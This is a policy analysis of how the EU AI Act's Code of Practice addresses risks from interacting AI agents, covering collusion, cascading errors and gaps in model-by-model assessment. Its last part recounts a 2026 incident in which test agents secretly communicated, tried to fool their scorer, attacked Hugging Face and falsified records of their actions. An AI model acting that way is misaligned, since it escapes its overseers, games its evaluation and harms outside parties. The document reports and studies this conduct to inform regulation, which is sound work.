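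Nine of the 14 capabilities make a model useful as an agent or hard to control as one. An agent that works overnight has to operate autonomously (item 5), learn new tasks as it goes (6) and plan over a long horizon (7). It also has to use tools (13), which includes "computer use", such as clicking through another program's menus. Item 14 is the control of physical systems. The other four are self-reasoning (8), evading human oversight (9), self-replication and self-improvement (10), and automating AI research and development (11). The remaining five capabilities, such as cyberattack and manipulation, matter for any model, whether or not it is used as an agent.

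All of these describe what one model can do. Interaction first appears among the propensities, where item 9 is "colluding" with other AI models or systems and item 10 is "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. The chapter doesn't define these three terms, but it defines "AI model" broadly enough to include models without systemic risk, so the other party can be any AI. For example, a frontier model that fixed prices with a small, cheap pricing bot would be colluding under item 9.

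Some other propensities also matter more when agents interact. Item 4 includes the tendency to "hallucinate", and one agent may pass an invented figure to another, which then acts on it. Item 7 is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the model's position would have. Two hotel managers who agreed on their room rates would break competition law, so a company should consider under this item whether its model would make the same agreement on their behalf.

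The affordances come closest to describing an ecosystem. Item 1 covers access to tools, "including other AI models/systems", and to critical infrastructure. Item 2 covers scalability, such as running many copies in parallel, and item 4 covers the level of human oversight. Item 8 is the number of users, including people who use the model inside someone else's product. Item 10 is the vulnerability of the environment the model might affect, and item 12 is "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems". The hypothetical run on a bank by savings assistants involves nearly all of these.

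These lists are somewhat stronger than they look, because the chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, and extends this to other forms of the word. Appendix 1.3.2 states that model propensities "include" collusion and mis-coordination, so a company that considers its model's propensities can't leave those two out. It can still decide they are irrelevant to the risks on its list, but Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of key decisions in its risk assessment, and the AI Office can ask to see them.

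A company may have to consider a tendency without having to test for it. Measure 3.2 of the Code requires tests only for risks that the company has identified as systemic, and those tests may cover the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects. A company that has identified no risk to which collusion is relevant does not have to test for collusion. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, goes slightly further than the Code by describing collusion and miscoordination as propensities "requiring evaluation".

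### Testing a model as an agent

A model becomes an agent through scaffolding, the software that gives it tools, stores its notes and feeds the result of each step back to it. Scaffolding can change how dangerous a model is. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in a chat window but carry it out when an agent splits the request into steps that each look harmless.

The principle of contextual assessment in recital (b) therefore covers the foreseeable software around a model and the computing power available when it runs.

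Appendix 3.2 makes much of this principle a duty. The company's tests must "match the expected use context", for instance by giving the model equivalent scaffolding or tools. The company must look at the AI systems it plans or is considering for its model, and at systems that already use similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own. For example, if a company knows that travel firms run booking agents on a rival's similar model, it can't test its own model only as a chatbot unless it can rule out that use.

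There is a good textual argument that a realistic test must sometimes include other agents, because Appendix 1.3.3 counts other AI systems as tools. If a travel assistant will normally contact an airline's booking agent, equivalent tool access would include a booking agent. The argument is weaker for agents that the assistant merely runs into, such as another assistant competing for the last hotel room, because neither is a tool of the other. A company could also point out that scaffolding and tools are only examples of what its tests might match.

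Two other duties can require tests with several agents:

- **Teams of attackers' agents.** Because tests must match what likely attackers could do, a company should test a team of agents if criminals could run fifty copies together, with one planning and the others searching for software flaws.
- **AI that monitors AI.** A company may use one model to watch another for signs of misbehaviour. If its case for releasing the second model depends on that monitoring, Appendix 3.3 requires it to test whether the monitoring works, taking into account the possibility that something subverts it. A test that never gave the two models a chance to collude would be hard to defend.

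In both cases one person or company controls all the agents, so the tests would reveal little about how agents with different owners behave towards each other.

Measure 3.2 reaches a bit further by requiring open-ended tests that look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, take this to include examining how a model behaves as part of an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over time. They add that a provider can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone builds the model into an agent with particular tools and surroundings. An open-ended test with other agents present would fit the wording of Measure 3.2 well, but it isn't required, because the measure specifies open-ended testing "of the model".

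The tests must also have external validity, meaning their results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the laboratory. A company can show this by, among other things, documenting how its test environment differs from the real world. Once most of a model's users run it as an agent among other agents, a company that tests it without other agents will have a large difference to explain.

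### Monitoring and documents

Post-market monitoring could reveal interactions that no test had included. *The Watermarking Era*, an issue of a newsletter on the AI Act, reports that on 17 July 2026 the AI Office explained to signatories how analysing a model's usage can form part of monitoring under Measure 3.5 (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office reasoned that information about how people use a model, and how the model then behaves, complements pre-release tests.

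This matters for agent ecosystems because a provider that runs its model on its own servers receives requests from every product built on that model. In the bank run, it might notice thousands of assistants deciding to withdraw money in the same minute, while each firm that sells an assistant sees only its own customers. The provider would still miss any assistants that run on other companies' models. Usage analysis is also only one of the methods a signatory must consider, so the signatory could choose others.

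The Model Report could also record how a model's role in an ecosystem changes, because the company must use it to explain its assumptions and uncertainty about how others will use the model and integrate it into AI systems. For example, a company might assume in its report that people will approve each payment an agent makes. If banks then let agents pay without approval, and this materially weakens the case for accepting the model's risks, the company must update the report and repeat the full risk assessment.

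### The clause on agent ecosystems

Measure 5.1(7) is the only provision that uses the phrase "ecosystems of AI agents". It gives three examples of techniques that could make them safe.

The first is model identification. If every agent disclosed which model it ran on, an airline could block agents with a known fault without blocking all the others. The second is specialised communication protocols, shared rules for how agents exchange messages. Nugteren notes that Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol already let agents from different providers work together on a large scale. Such protocols help create an ecosystem, but whether they also make it safer depends on what they require agents to disclose or check. The third is incident monitoring tools, which might alert several companies when their agents begin to fail together.

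Techniques of this kind are one item in a list of eight examples, so a signatory can comply with Measure 5.1 without using them. Nugteren's brief incorrectly states that the Code requires them.

But the clause could become more demanding in practice. Safeguards must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" to achieve their purpose. A company would first have to identify a systemic risk from interactions between agents, but if it found that risk unacceptable, it would have to reduce it before going ahead. Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests would hardly help if every request was harmless in itself, as in the bank run. Techniques like those in Measure 5.1(7) might then be the only way to meet the duty.

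### What the AI Office and outside experts have said

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* is the main official statement on the subject. It explains that agents are not a separate legal category and that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models both apply to them. It states that providers of models with systemic risk must consider a model's "agentic use". A model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

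The statement's examples of relevant provisions in the Code include autonomy, long-horizon planning, access to tools, human oversight, interactions with other AI, the rule on matching expected use, and Measure 5.1(7). The list omits collusion and mis-coordination, the two items most directly related to interaction, but it is only illustrative, so one shouldn't read much into the omission. The Commission also calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary" and says the AI Office has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents.

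In June 2025, a month before the final Code, the AI governance non-profit The Future Society published a longer analysis, Oueslati and Staes-Polet's *Ahead of the Curve*. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the draft report, Staes-Polet divided the duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. To identify risks, for example, model providers map the general ways harm could occur, and system providers and deployers deal with more specific scenarios. Staes-Polet emphasised that model providers bear a particular responsibility because they have the most resources and technical expertise.

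This division of labour is sensible for a single agent. It works less well for the bank run, which no firm selling savings assistants could have found by examining its own product. Gardhouse and colleagues are more critical of the Act's approach in *Regulating AI Agents*, which builds on the 2025 report. They argue that rules centred on separate models and systems will probably fail to address risks that arise when people deploy agents.

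In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) ask the AI Office to clarify what a provider must do about "foreseeable" integration into agents, what safeguards against loss of control are adequate for agents, and how providers should handle risks that emerge only from interactions. They write that the Code acknowledges these interaction risks but gives no guidance on how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for them.

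They are right that there is no guidance, but the question of responsibility has at least a partial answer, because Commitment 5 requires a provider to mitigate any systemic risk "stemming from" its model. It remains unclear when a risk that arises only when several companies' models interact counts as stemming from any one of them. The AI Office could settle this by issuing guidance, since recital (i) requires signatories to read the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance.

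### A conscientious evaluation and a minimal one

Suppose a provider learns that several banks are building savings assistants on its new model. A conscientious provider would list a bank run as a possible risk to economic security and go through the sources of risk in Appendix 1.3. It would then ask whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, as the definition of systemic risk requires.

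Research gives the provider some reason to take that question seriously. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports experiments in which models with greater general capabilities were substantially more likely to collaborate successfully in malicious scenarios, which suggests that at least one interaction risk grows with capability. The evidence is limited because the simulated agents had few possible actions. It also concerns deliberate collusion rather than a panic among obedient assistants, so the provider would need to test for a panic separately.

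To do so, it could simulate several hundred customers, each with an assistant, and spread a false rumour about one bank. It would give the assistants the tools and instructions the banks plan to use, and run some of them on other companies' models. It would then measure how many withdraw money, how quickly, and whether a person could intervene in time. Running the same assistants one at a time would show how much of the effect came from interaction.

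Nugteren recommends that the provider look systematically at how a model behaves under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions, and alongside systems that have different goals. She doesn't ask it to test every combination of agents, which would be impossible. Besides collusion and miscoordination, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) suggests looking for errors that spread from one agent to others and for agents that pass private information to places where it should not go.

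Collusion needs a separate test because agents that seem to cooperate may have hidden objectives. *Colosseum* (2026) provides a method for auditing collusion in groups of agents that are supposed to share a goal and can communicate through many channels. The provider might also test its model in combination with a weaker one. Nugteren cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone.

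A conscientious provider would also have outside evaluators repeat the important tests, and state in its Model Report which kinds of interaction nobody had tested. It would set a limit in advance, such as the largest share of deposits the assistants may withdraw before a person has time to react. After release, it would compare its simulation with how people use the model.

A provider that reads the Code minimally could stop much earlier. It also lists the bank run, but concludes that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities because a simple program can move money in response to a rumour. The Code then doesn't require the provider to build a scenario, run a simulation, estimate the harm or add safeguards for that risk. The provider tests its model for loss of control as a single agent with realistic tools, and the model passes because it obeys every instruction.

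Such a provider would still have to test teams of agents where attackers could plausibly use them, monitor its own products, and state its assumptions about how others will use the model. If the provider explained in its Model Report why it had dismissed the bank run, the AI Office could challenge that reasoning but would have no test results to check it against.

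## What does a model-by-model code miss when many agents interact?

Even a provider that does everything the Code requires can test only its own model, alongside whichever other agents it thinks to include. The argument that this leaves a gap has four steps:

1. The Code requires each provider to assess the risks that stem from its own model.
2. Some harms depend on how agents are combined, and not on any one model.
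3. No provider can see the whole combination.
4. So every Model Report can be correct while the agents together are unsafe.

The chapter's wording supports the claim about each provider's own model. A signatory identifies, analyses and accepts "the systemic risks stemming from the model". Even the "overall systemic risk" it must judge is the total for that model. Samwald and colleagues allow a company to write a single Model Report for several models if readers couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others, but the chapter has no equivalent for models from different companies.

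### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Suppose a pharmacy uses one agent that can read patients' prescriptions but can't send anything outside the pharmacy, and another that can email suppliers but can't open patient files. Neither can leak a prescription on its own. Then someone gives them a shared notes folder to coordinate orders. The first agent writes down which patients need a rare drug, the second pastes the note into an email, and a supplier now has the patients' names.

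*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The smallest case has three capabilities, two of which together produce the third. For example, reading and sending together make leaking possible. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result with two agents that are each safe on every input when run alone, but unsafe as a pair.

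These proofs show that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but not how often real agents become unsafe when combined. The counterexample in *Safety is Non-Compositional* is deliberately minimal. *Pandora's Toolbox* points out that a group of agents, viewed as a whole, is a bigger agent, so someone who could examine the whole pharmacy as one system could look for the leak in much the same way as in a single agent.

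Nobody the Code binds is in that position. The model providers don't know about the notes folder. The companies that built the agents know their own products, and the pharmacy knows about the folder but has never seen the models' test results. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that governing interacting agents requires "ecosystem-level information that no single actor can obtain on its own".

### A thousand agents with the same failure rate

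A danger can also stay hidden when the agents are all alike. Suppose a thousand pharmacies each use an agent to reorder medicines, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing in any given hour. That would be true if the agents failed independently, but also if they shared one fault that had a 1% chance of occurring in any hour and stopped all of them when it did.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
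|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular agent fails in an hour | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures per hour | 10 | 10 |
| A typical hour | Between 4 and 16 agents fail | No agents fail |
| 50 or more agents fail together | About once in 10^19 hours | Once in 100 hours, and then all 1,000 fail |
| Two particular agents fail in the same hour | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 100 hours |

If the failures are independent, the pharmacies can cope, because staff at the ten affected can order by phone or borrow stock from a neighbour. One would expect to wait many times the age of the universe to see fifty failures in one hour. With the shared fault, all thousand pharmacies stop ordering at the same time about every four days, and no neighbour has a working agent either.

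A year of testing one agent would show about 88 failures scattered at random, whether or not it shared a fault with other agents, so no amount of single-agent testing could distinguish the two cases. Running two agents side by side would distinguish them fairly quickly, because agents with a shared fault would always fail together.

The shared fault doesn't have to cause most of the failures. If it occurs with a probability of only 0.1% and the other nine-tenths of failures are independent, each agent still fails about 1% of the time, but all thousand fail together about once every six weeks.

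How well the Code deals with this depends on where the fault is. If all the agents run on one model and the fault is in that model, its provider can find it and has good reason to look. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say this kind of concentration is likely because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. They add that different companies' models may also share weaknesses, since their training data overlaps and may include text that other models wrote. In that case, each provider could find the fault in its own model without learning that its competitors' models had it too. If the fault is in an outside service that every agent consults, such as a database of drug names, testing the models might not reveal it.

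A shared model also makes errors harder to catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting one another. If a second agent checks the first one's orders but misreads the same drug name, the check adds less protection than it seems to.

### Local success and collective failure

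The report by Hammond and colleagues is the main taxonomy of such risks. Its three failure modes are the familiar miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and one of its authors, Anka Reuel, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. The report adds seven risk factors that can produce these failures:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another doesn't
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters how the whole group behaves
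- selection pressures, where competition favours agents with undesirable traits
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents can't make believable promises
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has
- multi-agent security, which covers new kinds of attack on or by groups of agents

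"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" warns that an AI system may work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm across the wider system. It illustrates this with two versions of GPT-3.5 trained to drive. One followed the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%) before this training and in 31 of 40 (77.5%) after it.

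The researchers designed the experiment so that the models' rules would conflict, and the models are old. But a more capable model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because each model was following its own rule correctly. Testing each one only with drivers from its own country might well have revealed no fault in either.

In another experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, they checked how many factual questions about the original article the model could still answer from the new version. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was spread evenly, each rewrite removed about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which might seem tolerable to someone testing a single rewrite. Today's models would probably lose less each time, but small losses still add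 up over enough rewrites.

Attacks can spread through a group much faster. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Gu and others (2024) that simulated networks of up to a million agents. In these simulations, one doctored image could compromise the whole network as agents passed it on in routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, it would reach a million in about 20 steps.

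### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing experiments show how agents can harm outsiders while each one does its job. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of language-model agents competed as sellers. When two identical agents both gave weight to future profits, they kept prices above the competitive level, by 57% with a recent closed-source model.

Making the agents less alike weakened the collusion, but pairing a large model with a small one did little to deter it. The large model set a high price and the small one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also mentions evidence that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion. A provider that tested its model against only one kind of competitor could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk of collusion.

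Small models can also produce tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. In the pricing game in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents started within five cents of the competitive price and played 300 rounds. A model with about 7 billion parameters, which is far below the AI Act's computation threshold, was enough to produce tacit collusion, and larger models behaved similarly.

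This result suggests that tacit collusion could spread to cheap agents everywhere, but also that, like the bank run, it may not be specific enough to the most advanced models to count as a systemic risk. That would make the Code harder to use against it. The earlier finding that more capable models collaborate more successfully in malicious scenarios doesn't contradict this, since deliberate plotting may require more capability than learning not to undercut a rival.

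It is also unclear how much it would help to tell agents not to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, agents responded to such an instruction. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes another experiment in which an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. A pricing agent's instructions usually come from the company that builds or uses it, which the Code doesn't bind.

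### Errors that surface somewhere else

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of agent systems from the original error to the first visible symptom, which appeared a median of five steps later. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and passed it to another, and an agent then acted on it. In 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, one of the systems studied, the run contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. In 26 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure.

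Because the sample consists of failures, it can't show how often agents fail. The researchers also had a complete record of each run. If the agents had belonged to several companies, one company might have seen the symptom while another had the record of its cause. Gardhouse and colleagues expect the same difficulty with serious-incident reports, since the information needed to establish a cause may be spread across several companies.

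How the agents are organised also matters. Zhou and Chen (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks to study the effects of lost or delayed messages and expired context. They compared three ways of organising the work and found that the choice substantially affected how well a team tolerated faults. When another company builds the team, the model provider usually has no say in that choice.

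Researchers disagree about how much testing agents separately can reveal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* holds that single-agent safety tests cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) offers a more optimistic view, at least about errors. It measures how each agent responds to a faulty input, then combines these measurements with the structure of the system to predict how strongly errors will spread, in relative terms.

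The second view seems right for this kind of failure, but a model-by-model assessment is still not enough, because predicting the failure requires knowing how the agents are connected as well as having measurements of each model. The provider can supply measurements of its model, but it is the company assembling the agents that knows how they are connected. Testing models separately is still worthwhile. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the reliability of single agents is central to how often failures cascade, since each cascade starts with one agent's error.

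### Abilities that no single model has

A group of agents may also be able to do things that none of its members can. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth assigns the tasks and writes the summary.

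The Code's capability tiers can miss dangers that arise from combining models, because each company applies the tiers to its own model. Suppose no single model could plan a major cyberattack, but a group of specialised agents from four companies could. Each company could truthfully report that its model was below the dangerous tier. The Code requires a company to test its model with realistic tools, which can include other agents, but the company would have to think of the right combination to test.

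Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also argue that businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough. If so, many members of a dangerous group might be below the Act's threshold. Their scenario is speculative, and they say it concerns a future large-scale network, not today's agents. But they think such a group might not be recognised immediately, which is a reason to start looking early.

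They propose four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents interact, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and outside regulation. They also suggest that a group of agents could be easier to govern than a single very capable model, provided that somebody is responsible for watching the group, because messages and payments between agents are easier to observe than the reasoning inside a model.

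### Who is outside the Code

Many of the decisions that shape an agent ecosystem belong to organisations that the Code doesn't bind. Some have other duties under the AI Act:

| Who | What they decide | Duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers, such as a pharmacy | Which agents to connect and what to let them do | Mainly for high-risk systems |
| Companies that build agents on other firms' models | Instructions, tools and the arrangement of agents | Mainly for high-risk systems |
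| Operators of agent protocols and marketplaces | How agents find and communicate with each other | Often none in that role |
| Providers of models below the systemic-risk threshold | How many of the cheaper agents behave | Basic model duties, but not Article 55 |
| Non-signatories that have models with systemic risk | The same as signatories | Article 55, without the Code's detailed commitments |

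A company can appear in more than one row. A signatory that uses another firm's agent in its own office is a deployer of that agent, and signing the code doesn't change its duties as a deployer.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. High-risk systems include those for screening job applicants, but an agent that only reorders stock would probably not qualify. Even where the duties apply, Gardhouse and colleagues find those of deployers limited. The provider must design a system so that people can oversee it, but the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

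Protocols and marketplaces are perhaps the Code's most important omission. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues expect shared protocols and the rapid growth in agents to create a new economic layer in which agents deal with one another. They call such protocols the "connective infrastructure" that lets agents find and combine each other's skills. Google and Anthropic have signed the Code, but their commitments cover their models, not the protocols they introduced.

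Gardhouse and colleagues identify a similar gap for companies that supply tools to agents. These companies are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which relies mostly on contracts to secure their cooperation with the makers of high-risk systems.

### How much of the gap other rules close

The duty in Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act covers systemic risks from a model's use, and the Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by other actors. A provider therefore can't ignore a risk just because another company built the agent. If all thousand pharmacy agents run on one model and share a fault in it, this duty could close most of the gap, as long as the risk meets the Act's definition of systemic.

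The Code helps much less when the agents run on several companies' models. Each provider would have to consider how its own model contributes to the danger, but it could neither inspect the other models nor change how a customer connects them. The Code's recitals encourage providers to cooperate with the companies that build on their models, and to make agreements to share information where that would help. Such agreements could let a provider see more of the overall system, but they are voluntary.

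The AI Office has information about more providers' models than any single provider does, because it receives every signatory's Model Report. Since July 2026 it also supervises some agents directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to give the Office exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group provides both. For example, the Office supervises both OpenAI's model and a shopping agent that OpenAI builds on it, but a national authority normally supervises an agent that a travel firm builds on the same model.

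The Office is also responsible for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, whoever made the model. It can demand access to a system, order a company to keep its data, inspect premises and impose fines. If two companies' agents interacted badly and both agents were under the Office's authority, it could obtain records from both companies and see parts of the interaction that no one can see now.

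But there are four exceptions to the rule on companies that provide both the model and the system:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices
- systems in the Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure
- certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide
- systems in the high-risk category for the administration of justice

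National authorities remain responsible for the areas excepted from the AI Office's supervision. These exceptions make sense where a specialised supervisor already exists, but they cover power grids and parts of finance, where a failure of many agents could do the most damage. The Office can supervise a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group, so an ordinary pharmacy that uses an agent stays under national supervision.

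The new Article 75 also has a more basic limit. It changes who enforces the Act's rules for AI systems, but it doesn't add a duty to keep a group of agents safe. Even with records from every company involved, the AI Office would have to show that one of them had broken an existing rule. The amendment therefore does more to help the Office get information than to establish who is responsible for how a group of agents behaves.

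Other EU laws apply to deployers and agent makers whether or not anyone signed the Code. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say an agent's actions can trigger rules on data protection, cybersecurity, online platforms and product liability, among others. They advise agent makers to start with a full inventory of what each agent does, which data it handles, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. If the two pharmacy agents leaked a prescription, data protection law would apply whichever models they used. A good inventory might have revealed the shared folder before the leak.

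These laws cover much of the harm traceable to a particular organisation. They do less about the thousand agents that fail at once, because each pharmacy might have chosen a reasonably reliable product and broken no rule. Competition law has a similar weakness. It forbids companies from agreeing on prices, but is much harder to apply when pricing agents settle on high prices without any agreement or contact between their owners.

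Finance is a partial exception, because EU law regulates exchanges as well as traders. Stock exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, even if no trader has done anything wrong. The AI Act places no comparable duty on operators of the protocols or marketplaces that agents use to deal with one another.

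## What have the incidents and first enforcement steps of 2026 shown?

Most of the evidence on interacting agents comes from proofs and simulations, but a real case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages without permission and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Three weeks later the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about this and similar incidents.

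### The attack on Hugging Face

The numbers come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many had impossible tasks because of a flaw in the test, and they began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly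 to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Together, the agents achieved things that they could not have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, handed out about a tenth of all assignments. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

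Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff at a security conference, that OpenAI had an earlier warning. OpenAI had found the agents' message board, reset it and closed the weaknesses that made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring had not caught the behaviour, which came to light after roughly two months through an unrelated outage.

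The published accounts are incomplete. METR's data left out a small fraction of the agents' activity, and there was so much of it that METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". Its investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed some matters.

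### Loss of control, cyber offence or both?

Tech Policy Press reported that experts saw both risks in the attack. Loss of control fits the Code's definitions better, because it requires only that humans can no longer reliably direct a model, and these agents knowingly went beyond their task. That is true whether or not OpenAI could have switched them all off.

The Code's cyber offence risk is mainly about helping people carry out attacks, and nobody intended this one. One could still argue that the models' skills enabled the attack, and a company must assess both risks anyway. The difference matters more for safeguards, because training a model to refuse criminals' requests does little if the model starts the attack itself. Isolation and monitoring might stop such an attack.

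The attack was also a fairly easy case for a code that works model by model, because OpenAI ran all the agents, chose the models, built the test environment and held the records. It still did not prevent the attack. An agent ecosystem with several providers and users would have none of these advantages.

### What the risk assessment should have covered

OpenAI has signed the whole Code, but the Code doesn't require it to publish its full risk assessment, so outsiders can't check what the assessment covered. They can still say what a careful one would have included.

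Under the Code, companies must consider collusion with other AI systems, evasion of human oversight, access to tools, and many copies running in parallel. All four were present in July. Companies must also consider past incidents and near misses, and the earlier message board was clearly one. After finding the board, OpenAI had reason to ask whether agents would look for another channel, instead of only closing that one.

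The tests were dangerous. A company that follows the Code's rules on realistic testing may run its most capable hacking model with its fewest restrictions. The sandboxes in the Code's security appendix are meant to stop a model from copying itself out, which is a different danger from agents attacking somebody else.

A useful scenario would have specified that thousands of agents share one internal service, that some have impossible tasks, and that cheating is the only way to get a good score. Testing one agent at a time would have missed the cooperation, but a trial with a few dozen agents might have revealed it and would also have tested the monitoring.

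### Did OpenAI have to report it?

A break-in at a software platform doesn't obviously fit the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out. It might count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights if the agents took personal data.

The Code fits better because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they become aware of their model's involvement. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI's deadline was 21 July if it learned of its involvement on 16 July, but 17 July if it already knew on 12 July, when the attack wound down.

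Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes an official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. The official didn't give dates or say whether the briefings met the requirements for a formal report.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the tests took place before the internal model reached the market.

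Two other OpenAI incidents show how much these definitions matter. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered what the agents were doing. OpenAI later filed an incident report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when OpenAI filed it. Nobody has shown measurable harm, so it isn't clear that any of the Code's deadlines applied.

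The other incident is named after RubyGems, a repository of software packages. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. That leaves much of the initial judgement to the company, which has an interest in the outcome.

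### Does the Act cover models that nobody can buy?

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If the AI Act doesn't cover internal models, it may miss the most capable ones while companies keep them in-house.

The main argument for excluding them is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the EU for distribution or use in the course of commercial activity. On an ordinary reading, a company that tests an unreleased model on its own computers hasn't placed it on the market.

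The opposing argument starts with Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would add little if nothing before release counted. Providers may also have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk before they finish training it, so at least some duties begin before release.

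This argument has limits. "Development" could refer to choices during training that cause harm only after launch, such as poor data filtering. Article 2(8) also restricts the scope of the whole Act, so a duty inside the Act can't easily override it. Even if Article 55(1)(b) does cover development, the duty to report incidents is in Article 55(1)(c), which doesn't contain the word.

Recital 97 supports both sides. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The next sentence excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

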